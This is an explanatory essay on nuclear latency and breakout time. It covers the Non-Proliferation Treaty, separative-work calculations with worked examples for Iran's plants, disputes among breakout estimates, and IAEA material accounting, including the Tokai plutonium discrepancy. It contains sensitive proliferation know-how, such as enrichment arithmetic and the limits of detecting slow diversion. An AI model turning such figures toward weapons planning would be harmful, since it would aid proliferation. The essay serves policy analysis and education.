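# Nuclear latency and breakout time, and whether latent AI capability could be managed the same way

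## What nuclear latency is

Nuclear latency is the condition of a state that has the material, plants and skills to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not built them. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counted 31 countries that had acquired the capacity to build a bomb, ten of which went on to do so. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014), a report on a workshop at the Wilson Center in Washington, traces concern about latency back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, the American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Both already recognised that a civilian power programme could turn into a military one.

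### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, whose atoms split when hit by a neutron and release more neutrons. If enough of it is brought together fast enough, the chain reaction grows exponentially. In practice, weapons use highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in usable form, so a state has to make it in specialised plants. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) treats this step as the critical bottleneck in building a weapon.

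The uranium route starts from ore in which about 0.7 percent of the uranium is U-235, the fissile isotope. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is chemically identical and very slightly heavier, so no simple chemical process can separate them. Most modern enrichment plants spin uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, draw off the fraction with slightly more U-235, and repeat the process in the next machine. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the usual enrichment levels as under 5 percent U-235 for power reactors, up to 20 percent for some research reactors, and about 90 percent for weapons. The same machines work at every level, so an operator who can enrich uranium for reactor fuel can feed the product back in and keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb.

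In a reactor, some of the U-238 in uranium fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, so an ordinary power reactor makes plutonium whatever its owner intends. The plutonium can't be used in a bomb until a reprocessing plant dissolves the intensely radioactive spent fuel behind heavy shielding and separates the plutonium chemically. Reprocessing also has a civilian use, because it can extract 25 to 30 percent more energy from used fuel, according to the University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems (2026). The United States has a policy against reprocessing, but Japan has had the technology since the 1970s and has no such policy.

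*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) reproduces a 2005 tally by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory of countries' efforts at enrichment and reprocessing. Eighteen countries had taken an interest in centrifuge enrichment, and seven had produced more than gram quantities of material. The average time to significant production was 14 years. For reprocessing, 13 of 19 countries had succeeded, and the average time was ten years. By contrast, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated in 1977 that a state that already had fissile material could turn it into metal and design, build and test a weapon within one year if it did these jobs in parallel.

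Both sets of figures are rough. Sagan objects that the laboratory's averages combine advanced and poor economies and ignore export controls, which have tightened over time. He also objects that Wohlstetter's one-year estimate assumes American competence and a government that never wavers. Still, the difference between ten or more years and one is large enough to allow for considerable error, which is why analysts look first at whether a state can make the material.

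### How much is enough for one weapon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections, known as safeguards, around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which the agency defines as uranium with at least 20 percent U-235, it is 25 kilograms of U-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. Below 20 percent, it rises to 75 kilograms of U-235, because further enrichment would leave some of the U-235 in the waste. Reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent contains that much U-235 in 1.5 tonnes of uranium.

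According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, these figures include an allowance for losses in manufacture and rest on assumptions about the bomb-maker's skill. They are therefore neither the minimum for a bomb nor the exact contents of one, though people often read them that way. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions and uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Changing the IAEA's number is difficult because halving it would require the agency, which is already short of money, to inspect about twice as often. So an estimate that a state is some number of weeks from "one bomb's worth" depends on a convention, and a skilled state might need less material.

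### The terms, and where writers draw the line

Hedging is the deliberate form of latency, in which a state keeps a weapons option open while holding back from building weapons. It lies between pursuing a weapon and giving one up. Ariel Levite, once a senior official of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early account of hedging in *Never Say Never Again*, offering it as part of the explanation for why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people predicted in the 1960s never appeared. One participant in the workshop that Pilat reported said that, in practice, a hedging state differs by also working on things beyond nuclear material, such as weapon design.

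Breakout is a rush to build a weapon using known facilities and material. American writers often use "sneak-out" for a covert rush at undeclared sites. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, describes an intermediate case, "creep-out", in which a state slowly builds up material at inspected plants so that either option becomes easier later.

Breakout time is the time needed to make enough weapon-grade material for one nuclear weapon. It doesn't include weaponisation, the work of turning that material into a device that can be detonated on demand. The Arms Control Association estimates that, before the attacks of June 2025, Iran could have made enough weapon-grade material for several bombs within a week, but would likely have needed up to six months to build warheads. Headlines about a state being "days from a bomb" usually refer to breakout time.

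Writers agree on the general idea of latency but set different thresholds for it. The simplest test, used in *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019), is whether a state has an operational capability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. This is easy to check, but it puts a state with a laboratory that separates a few grams in the same class as one with an industrial plant. Matthew Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence without Arms*, addresses this by distinguishing partial from full latency, according to a review note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Another test is whether the state has accumulated one significant quantity of nuclear material.

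A third group of writers uses time as the measure. Sagan defines latency as how quickly a state could build a weapon from its current position. Levite and Dalton define a "threshold" state as one that could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. In their view, a state that has finished components but has not assembled them has already passed the threshold. They reserve the word "latency" for capability that accumulated without a weapons plan, which is stricter than most usage.

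A loose definition of latency produces implausible lists of latent states. Several political scientists measured latency by general industrial indicators, such as steel and nitric acid production, car manufacturing, and a few years of running a research reactor. Sagan found that one such dataset rated Trinidad and Tobago as closer to a weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. A similar problem arose after Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2004 that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how for a bomb, and that the world was relying on their good intentions "if they have the required fissile material". Greenpeace and others dropped that condition and claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within months.

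Even states that meet the stricter tests could need very different amounts of time to build a bomb. An article in War on the Rocks estimates that a state with enrichment or reprocessing technology is perhaps just a few months from a bomb. Sagan discusses an engineering model by Robert Harney and colleagues in which a state that starts with a prototype enrichment plant needs about four years. Part of the gap must come from the size of the plant, and part comes from assumptions about the builder, since Harney's schedule includes months of careful American-style testing that a government in a hurry could skip. The time also depends on the goal, because one crude device takes much less work than a set of warheads that fit on missiles. Sagan concludes that any single general measure of latency is probably a chimera. That seems right, though a plant that can make fissile material remains the best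 place to start.

### What the treaty forbids and what it permits

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the main legal limit. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article II, every other party undertakes "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. Article III requires those states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article IV affirms the parties' "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes if they comply with the ban, and the treaty does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing.

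The treaty also does not define "manufacture". Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, point out that it does not define a nuclear weapon either, or say what evidence would show that a state is seeking one. It therefore permits a wide range of activities. Levite and Dalton note that no treaty rule bans enriching uranium beyond 20 percent or casting uranium or plutonium into metal outright, though both have few civilian uses. They argue that the negotiators understood this. Many governments would give up nuclear weapons only if they could keep some way to get them in an emergency, and a participant in Pilat's workshop thought the treaty could not have come into force otherwise.

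Article X lets a party withdraw from the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party itself judges whether events qualify. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of what the events are.

An enrichment plant takes years to build, but a finished one may need much less than three months, the notice a state must give before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to produce a bomb's worth of material. A state could in principle enrich uranium under inspection without breaking the rules, give notice, and begin on the weapon when the notice ran out. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, did not wait that long. When it declared its withdrawal in January 2003, it maintained that it had already served nearly all of its notice under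 an earlier announcement and owed no more. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) sets out the dispute. The IAEA's board found the country in further breach of its safeguards obligations and referred the matter to the Security Council.

### What is hidden about it

The enrichment and reprocessing plants that give a country nuclear latency are mostly in plain view, even though "latent" suggests something hidden. They are big and expensive, their owners usually declare them, and inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out. A government that wants others to know how close it is to a weapon may even advertise them.

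Weaponisation is much harder to detect because it involves small teams, computers and conventional explosives, and needs no nuclear material until late in the process. The IAEA's remit covers nuclear material and related activities, and Levite and Dalton note that no other international body has a formal mandate to check the rest of a weapons programme. Pilat describes weaponisation work as an indicator of intent that is hard to see and highly ambiguous.

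The IAEA calls a facility undeclared if a state had a duty to report it and did not. The agency looks for signs of such facilities across the whole country, but acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. What it can see also depends on access, which can end, as it did in Iran when the agency withdrew its inspectors after the strikes of June 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) described the status of Iran's programme in October 2025 as unclear.

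Inspectors cannot measure a state's intentions. The IAEA's analysis of the paths a state could take to a weapon deliberately excludes any judgement of whether the state intends to take one. Outsiders who judge intentions have often erred towards alarm, and *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite, 2019) argues that intelligence estimates and later scholarship ascribed a wish for weapons to states that had little or none. Sometimes a government may have no settled intention, and Sagan uses Itty Abraham's phrase "nuclear ambivalence" for cases where leaders are undecided or disagree with each other. Even a spy with perfect access to such a government could not establish whether it intends to build a weapon, and the spy's report could be out of date after the next election or war.

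Other countries can see much of a latent state's capability but have to guess whether it will decide to build a weapon. How tolerable this is depends on whether the state's restraint lasts and whether others would notice in time if it failed. Histories of particular states, statistical comparisons across all of them, and theories of how rivals behave when each could arm help answer the first question. Engineering estimates of how long a dash to a weapon would take help answer the second, as do records of what inspectors have caught and missed. The same issue now arises for artificial intelligence, where many companies and governments might come to hold permitted systems that are one step from dangerous ones. The evidence on AI is newer, mainly estimates and models published in 2025 and 2026.

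## How breakout time is calculated

Breakout time for uranium is the effort needed to turn the uranium a state already has into enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon, divided by the effort its centrifuges can deliver in a day. Both are measured in separative work units (SWU), and anyone can do the calculation using the IAEA's published reports. Even so, estimates for Iran around 2013 ranged from three weeks to 18 months. Analysts mostly agreed about the formula but disagreed about the inputs.

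### The separative work formula

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into two streams. The product has more U-235 than the feed, and the tails, or waste, have less. Let F, P and W stand for the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and let xF, xP and xW stand for the fraction of each that is U-235. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives two balance equations:

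F = P + W

F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

The first means that all the uranium that goes in must come out, and the second means the same for the U-235. Together they give the amount of feed for any chosen product:

F = P · (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

The effort depends on a "value function", where x is the fraction of U-235 and ln is the natural logarithm:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the uranium gets closer to being purely one isotope or the other, so it measures how thoroughly a kilogram of uranium has been sorted. The separative work, S, is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

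S = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

The answer is in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU. Physicists chose the function so that a centrifuge does roughly the same number of SWU per year whether the gas inside it is natural uranium or nearly weapon-grade. Dividing the size of a job by a plant's yearly capacity therefore gives an estimate of how long the job will take. This is also why the fuel industry bills by the SWU.

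### A worked example

Suppose a state wants 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, starts with natural uranium (0.711 percent U-235) and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. The feed equation gives 25 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 5,456 kilograms, of which 5,431 end up as tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. So:

S = (25 × 1.758) + (5,431 × 5.771) − (5,456 × 4.869) ≈ 4,800 SWU

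To convert SWU into days, we need to know a country's enrichment capacity. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, estimated that just before the strikes of June 2025 Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz could deliver up to about 38,336 SWU a year and its smaller one at Fordow about 8,887. Together that is roughly 130 SWU a day. The table applies the formula to three starting materials.

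| Starting material | U-235 left in tails | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time at both plants | Time at Fordow alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,456 kg | about 4,800 SWU | 37 days | 198 days |
| Enriched to 5% | 1% | 556 kg | about 960 SWU | 7 days | 40 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 20% | 44 kg | about 56 SWU | 10 hours | 2 days |

These are theoretical minimums, calculated as if every machine ran perfectly and the operator lost no time switching from one kind of production to another.

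The times drop so steeply because most of the work comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 19, at 20 percent there are four, and at 90 percent there is one for every nine atoms of U-235. Enriching uranium to 5 percent for reactor fuel removes about 120 of the original 140 U-238 atoms, and going on to 90 percent removes almost all of the remaining 19. A plant that starts with 5 percent uranium also has only about a tenth as much material to process as one that starts with natural uranium.

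Part of the drop in the table comes from differences in the tails, though. An operator with plenty of enriched uranium and little time can leave a lot of U-235 in the tails. Starting from uranium enriched to 5 percent, the job takes about 1,390 SWU with tails at 0.3 percent, but 960 with tails at 1 percent and 17 percent more feed. A spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, published by the Washington Institute, allows a fairer comparison because it holds the tails at 0.4 percent throughout. Each kilogram of 90 percent uranium then takes 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from uranium at 3.67 percent and 18 from uranium at 19.75 percent. So a state that has enriched its uranium to just under 20 percent, a level with civilian uses, has already done about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent.

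The same division works for any enrichment plant. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the combined capacity of the Japanese and Brazilian companies at 100,000 SWU in 2022, which gives a breakout time of 18 days from natural uranium. For Urenco, the European enrichment company, it is under three hours. The calculation measures industrial capacity, so a large civilian industry will always have a short breakout time. It is not a forecast, since Urenco built its plants to make reactor fuel.

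### Which inputs move the answer

The stock of enriched uranium usually matters most. After the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimated that a hidden plant with 3,132 centrifuges would need 496 days to make material for five weapons from natural uranium, 153 days from 5 percent enriched uranium and 15 days from 60 percent enriched uranium. These estimates exclude the time to build the plant.

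Even a small change in enrichment level can matter. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, calculated that 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium takes 1,250 kilograms of feed at 3.5 percent but only 900 at 4.5 percent. In February 2020 Iran had about 1,113 kilograms of suitable material, which was enough at the higher level and not at the lower one. The IAEA had reported the bulk of it as enriched "up to" 4.5 percent, so outsiders didn't know the average. Albright and Burkhard got 3.1 months on one assumption and 4.6 on the other, though the longer figure also includes about three weeks of set-up time. (Stock figures hold a trap as well, because some refer to uranium and others to uranium hexafluoride gas, which is about 48 percent heavier for reasons that have nothing to do with U-235. In fact 300 kilograms of the gas contain only 203 kilograms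 of uranium.)

Breakout time also depends on the output of each centrifuge. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, delivers 0.8 SWU a year, the later IR-2m 4 and the IR-6 6.6. The IR-1 figure is based on years of production records. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), the advanced models have no comparable public record, so estimates of their output are less precise. A 2013 study that Albright and Burkhard cite estimated that breakout at a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges would take 2.2 months if each delivered 5 SWU a year, but 4.5 months if each delivered 3.

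The amount needed for one weapon is partly a convention, as with the IAEA's significant quantity. In *The Iranian Nuclear Program*, Maseh Zarif (2012) estimated that Fordow would need 4.3 months to make 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium but 1.9 months to make 15. Reducing the material by 40 percent cut the time by more than half, presumably because Iran's limited stock of more highly enriched uranium covered a larger share of the smaller amount. The usual 25 kilograms is also slightly less than the IAEA's significant quantity, which comes to about 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment.

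### Why experts disagreed about the same programme

In September 2012 Zarif's shortest estimate for 25 kilograms was three weeks. That autumn the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by David Albright, estimated that breakout at Natanz would take at least two to four months, according to USIP's *Iran's Enrichment Pace*. In August 2013 Wilner reported in the Jerusalem Post that Iran could produce the material in one to two months, and that 3,000 new IR-2m centrifuges would soon cut this to eight to ten days. In October Albright's group and engineers at the University of Virginia calculated 1.0 to 1.6 months. An Iranian website then published a study estimating at least 18 months.

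*Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, by Albright and Stricker, recalculates the Iranian figure one input at a time. The original study counted only the 9,000 or so IR-1 centrifuges that were running, with a total output of 6,860 to 10,800 SWU a year. It began with a reasonable requirement of 6,000 SWU (the formula gives about 5,700 with tails of 0.2 percent), then raised it to 10,000 to allow for inefficiency, which the output figures already included. Removing the double count reduces the time to between 6.7 and 10.5 months. The study also ignored Iran's stock of 3.5 percent enriched uranium. Starting from that stock leaves about a third of the work, which would take 2.2 to 3.5 months. If Iran also switched on another 9,000 IR-1s that were installed but idle, the time would halve to between 1.1 and 1.8 months.

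The Iranian study also allowed six months or more for adapting the plant. Albright and Stricker allowed some weeks, for a total of two to three months. They declined to explain the adaptation time in detail because it is sensitive, so the reader has to take it partly on trust. They do note that Iranian officials had talked of about a day. The rest of their correction uses the study's own numbers and is hard to dispute.

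Breakout estimates can also be too short. Albright and Burkhard warn that the textbook formula, used alone, greatly understates the time for a programme like Iran's, whose machines broke often and ran well below the ideal. Their own calculator adds corrections from computer simulations. They describe the result as a realistic minimum, the fastest that Iran could credibly go, not the most likely time. A worst-case estimate and a best guess should be different numbers, and headline writers rarely specify which one they are quoting.

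Some disagreements over breakout time were about judgement. International Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) argued that experts estimate breakout time rather than calculate it, since they have to guess at average efficiency, the time needed to prepare feed and adapt the plant, and how much waste the operator would recycle. In an earlier and wider dispute, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp of Princeton University estimated in 2009 that Iran would need one to three years to break out, and *Nuclear Weapon Breakout Scenarios* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2009) called the estimate flawed.

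Al-Monitor's *US experts converge on breakout formula for Iran talks* (2015) reported that by February 2015 the US government's estimates differed little from Albright's. This is only mildly reassuring, because two groups using the same IAEA data and similar assumptions would be expected to agree. Other estimates still differed. Olli Heinonen, once the IAEA's head of safeguards, calculated a breakout time of three months for 9,000 IR-1s fed with uranium enriched to 3.5 percent in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gave less than two months for about the same number of machines.

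Politics could also influence the inputs on the American side. US officials defended the 2015 nuclear deal by saying it would keep Iran at least 12 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives 12.4 months for the deal's first day, but only if Iran left 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges in storage while racing for a bomb. If Iran reinstalled them, the time falls to seven or eight months. Albright and Burkhard think reinstallation more likely, and it's hard to see why a government in a hurry would leave some of its best centrifuges unused.

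### The plutonium route

Breakout time on the plutonium route depends on how much irradiated fuel the state has and how quickly it can process that fuel, not on SWU. A reactor makes plutonium at a rate that depends on its power and on how long the fuel stays in. The state then has to separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant and convert it to metal. If it has spent fuel but no such plant, most of the breakout time is construction time. If it has a working plant and a store of separated plutonium, the slow part is over and only conversion remains.

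Iran was one of the slower cases. In 2013 it was planning to start a heavy-water reactor at Arak, and Wilner reported that the reactor would probably take over a year to yield plutonium for weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran had no plant to separate the plutonium, and the 2015 deal required the reactor to be redesigned to produce less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year. At that rate, Iran would need more than eight years to accumulate the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms, even if it kept all the plutonium.

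The Iranian study estimated that making a weapon with plutonium from Arak would take five to seven years. Albright and Stricker objected that it added up the time for each step, as if a government would wait for the reactor to finish before starting on the separation plant. They also thought its estimate of two years for irradiation was far too long. But they gave no figure of their own for the plutonium route, and I know of no public formula for it that is as simple as the one for enrichment.

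Other governments worried about the date the Arak reactor would start, well before any plutonium would be available. Bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material over nearby towns, so a government that wanted to destroy Arak had a strong reason to do it before it started.

### What the number leaves out

Breakout time ends when the enriched uranium is ready, while it is still a gas. Estimates of how long weaponisation would take Iran range from about two weeks to two years.

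One reason for the spread is that people count from different starting points. Much of the weaponisation work needs no weapon-grade uranium, so a state can do it during enrichment or years before. When the two jobs run in parallel, the slower one determines the total time. The Congressional Research Service reports that at the end of the 2015 negotiations US intelligence expected weaponisation to take a year and enrichment at least a year, for a total of about one year because they would run in parallel. By 2022 the enrichment time had fallen to about a week, but the State Department still put weaponisation at roughly a year. On those figures, a fifty-fold drop in breakout time hardly changed the date of the first bomb. It mainly shortened the period in which outsiders could watch the more visible job, enrichment at inspected plants, to about a week of that year.

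Estimates also differ because "a weapon" can mean a crude device or a warhead that fits on a missile. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares American and Israeli estimates from before the 2025 strikes. US intelligence estimated one to two weeks for the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. Both could be right, since they were estimating the time needed to build different things. In *Ex-intel, atomic chiefs*, a former head of Israeli military intelligence and a former atomic energy official made much the same point about estimates that then ran from three months to two years, and considered each defensible.

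The sharpest dispute is about how much Iran had already done. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Lessons from China* presents a study by Hui Zhang, who argued from China's first bomb that Iran might need only three to five weeks after it had the uranium. Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on Iran’s short timeline*, replied that China assembled its device so quickly because everything else was ready. They estimate that Iran would need about six months from the decision to build. That seems the better reading of the evidence, but they concede that the time after enrichment could be shorter if Iran first managed four months of secret preparation. They think it would then be at least double Zhang's figure, which could still mean as little as six to ten weeks.

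Breakout estimates also generally assume that a dash would avoid the breakdowns and sabotage that had slowed Iran's programme for years. The weapon itself can fail too, and Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies pointed out to Wilner that North Korea's first nuclear test was a fizzle.

A government is also unlikely to want just one bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, an earlier edition of Lincy and Milhollin's work, argued that a state would have to test its first device, which would use up all the material from the dash and leave nothing to deter retaliation. International Crisis Group reasoned that needing two bombs' worth of material doubles the breakout time, and that a small arsenal multiplies it several times. This objection was strong while Iran's stock was small and low in enrichment, but it weakened considerably as the stock grew.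 By May 2025, on Lincy and Milhollin's figures, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for five weapons in about a week, so the material for the second to fifth would have added only days.

The estimate also covers only known plants, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government had thought Iran more likely to use covert ones. It also notes that officials used breakout time as a proxy to quantify their negotiating goals. People who accept the proxy still disagree about how much time is enough. Albright and Stricker argue that few international responses, even military ones, take less than six to twelve months to organise. International Crisis Group counters that the United States could launch air strikes within days, so there is little practical difference between six months and 24.

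One way to include the missing steps is to simulate the whole project. *Nuclear Weapons Latency* describes a model that treats a weapons programme as a network of tasks, each with an uncertain duration. The model produces a spread of times to a deliverable weapon, which is a more honest answer than a single figure. Its developers checked it against the American, Pakistani and South African programmes. When they applied it to South Korea, commercial enrichment shortened the time more than either of two kinds of reprocessing. But the model requires an estimate for every task, including those that states hide, and it assumes that the government has already decided to build.

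### How past forecasts turned out

According to Lincy and Milhollin, no state has ever diverted inspected material and rushed to build a bomb, so nobody can check a breakout estimate against a real breakout. The enrichment half of the calculation is still fairly reliable, because the same formula applies to the machines' ordinary production, which inspectors measure. The closest test of the rest is the record of whole weapons programmes and of attempts to predict them.

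Programmes have usually been slower than one would expect from the technology. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counted seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and they took longer, even though knowledge had spread and equipment had improved. He argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that if technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the early projects should have been slower.

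Hymans blames bad management. A review by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) recounts his main example, Iraq, where in 1987 Saddam Hussein's cousin Hussein Kamel took over a project that had slowly begun to make progress. Kamel abruptly switched from the enrichment method Iraq had been developing to centrifuges, turned to black-market suppliers who exposed the work to foreign scrutiny, and intimidated the scientists.

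This is good evidence against assuming that a government will perform as well as its equipment allows. It's weaker evidence about breakout, because Hymans measures from the start of a project, and much of that time went into building plants that a latent state already has. Management may not be the only cause, since export controls and inspections also tightened after 1970. His findings probably apply best to weaponisation, where a latent state may still have most of the work to do, and least to the last few weeks of enrichment at a plant that has been running for years.

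Forecasters have erred in both directions. As the Second World War ended, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. They tested one in August 1949. *Misunderestimation* (2006), apparently an early version of Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's study of the wider American record, found that the United States had overestimated the progress of some weapons programmes and underestimated that of others. No simple correction, such as doubling every official estimate, would have made the forecasts right.

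American assessments of proliferation show signs of improvement. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* scores them country by country and tests several explanations for why they got better. But surprises continued. According to a New York Times report cited by Good Authority, President Trump was told his administration would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's development of a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea test-fired its first intercontinental missiles in 2017, during his first year in office.

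## How breakout is monitored, and what inspections have caught

Inspectors cannot stop a state from breaking out. They can only help other governments find out while there is still time to act. That time is the warning time, the part of breakout time that remains once someone has detected the dash:

warning time = breakout time − delay before detection

Other governments then have to agree on what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. If that takes longer than the warning time, the inspectors will have detected the breakout too late for anyone to prevent it.

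In mid-2025, Iran's Fordow plant had a breakout time of about 40 days starting from uranium enriched to 5 percent. If inspectors came every 30 days and Iran began breakout the day after a visit, they would discover it 29 days in, with 11 days left. Starting from 60 percent, Fordow needed two days, so inspectors on the same schedule would probably discover the breakout only after the uranium was gone. Turning the uranium into a weapon would take some more time, but by then Iran could have moved it to a building that no outsider knew about.

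### Declarations and accounts

The IAEA's system starts with the state's own declarations. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for treaty members without nuclear weapons, the state lists its nuclear material and reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end. It also has to describe any new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and inspectors check the finished building against the description.

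The plant's operator keeps accounts of the material, and closes them by measuring everything on site:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". At most reactors, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, it rarely is, because measurements have errors and some material sticks inside pipes.

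Inspectors check a state's accounts of its nuclear material by measuring a random sample. The IAEA sets the sample size at n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, D is the number a state would have to empty to collect one significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of the sample missing all of the emptied containers. With 100 containers holding 2 kilograms of plutonium each, a state would have to empty four to collect a significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms. Inspectors would need to measure 44 containers for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty one, but only six for a 20 percent chance. The agency uses both levels, depending on the case.

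Sampling detects empty containers well. It is less reliable when a state takes a little material from each container, because the loss can be smaller than the measurement error, which is large at a big plant.

### A worked example, and the Tokai discrepancy

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 8,000 (roughly the amount Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle each year), ships out 7,900 and ends with 260. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 200 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 260 = 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities.

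The IAEA's glossary gives an expected error of 1 percent for closing the accounts at such a plant. For 8,000 kilograms, that is a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so a gap of 40 kilograms is ordinary. Analysts typically treat a gap as statistically significant only when it exceeds two or three standard deviations, which here means 160 or 240 kilograms.

With the alarm set at 160 kilograms, a plant from which nothing had been taken would set it off by chance in about 2.3 percent of years. If the state had taken 8 kilograms, enough for one weapon, the rate would rise to about 2.9 percent. The state would have to take 160 kilograms before the accounts alone gave inspectors an even chance of noticing.

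The 1 percent figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But even at a quarter of that error, one standard deviation would be 20 kilograms. Closing the accounts every month makes a sudden removal easier to detect, since 1 percent of a month's throughput is only about 7 kilograms. It helps less against slow theft, because a scale that reads slightly wrong will do so every month, and those errors add up.

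In January 2003, Japan's science ministry announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The newspaper Dawn reported that the shortfall was enough for 25 bombs, and that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms in total.

The IAEA replied that it was still confident no one had diverted any material. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* attributes the problem to how the operator had measured plutonium that went into the liquid waste tanks. Japan agreed in 1996 to let inspectors take random samples of the waste, and by 1998 the agency had told Japan that the results differed from the operator's figures. The two sides then worked on better measurements. In April 2003 the ministry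 revised the gap down to 59 kilograms, blamed a computational error for the earlier figure, and ruled out any loss or removal, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

This explanation is believable because the agency's own samples pointed to the waste, and 59 kilograms is a little under 1 percent of the total, about the error one would expect. But that amount is also more than seven significant quantities, and the accounts alone could not have ruled out a theft of that size. Sorting out the accounts took about five years after Japan received the sampling results.

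How people interpret such a gap also depends on whom they trust. In a separate Japanese case in the 1990s, WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported that officials had known since 1988 about a build-up of plutonium residue, which reached 70 kilograms. Japan insisted that it knew where the material was and that inspectors had verified it. The physicist Jinzaburo Takagi asked why Japan could get away with this when North Korea was under attack because it was suspected of having less.

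CNIC's *Data*, a commentary on Japan's plutonium stocks by an anti-nuclear group in Tokyo, warns that gaps in a plant's plutonium accounts could stay below one significant quantity every year and still add up to more than that over several years. The Japanese government replied that inspectors use seals and surveillance as well as accounting.

### Seals, cameras and deadlines

Seals save inspectors from repeatedly measuring the same material. If a container of plutonium still has an intact seal, its contents should be unchanged since the last visit. Some seals use a loop of fibre-optic cable and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor storerooms and doorways between visits and, if the state agrees, can send their data directly to the IAEA.

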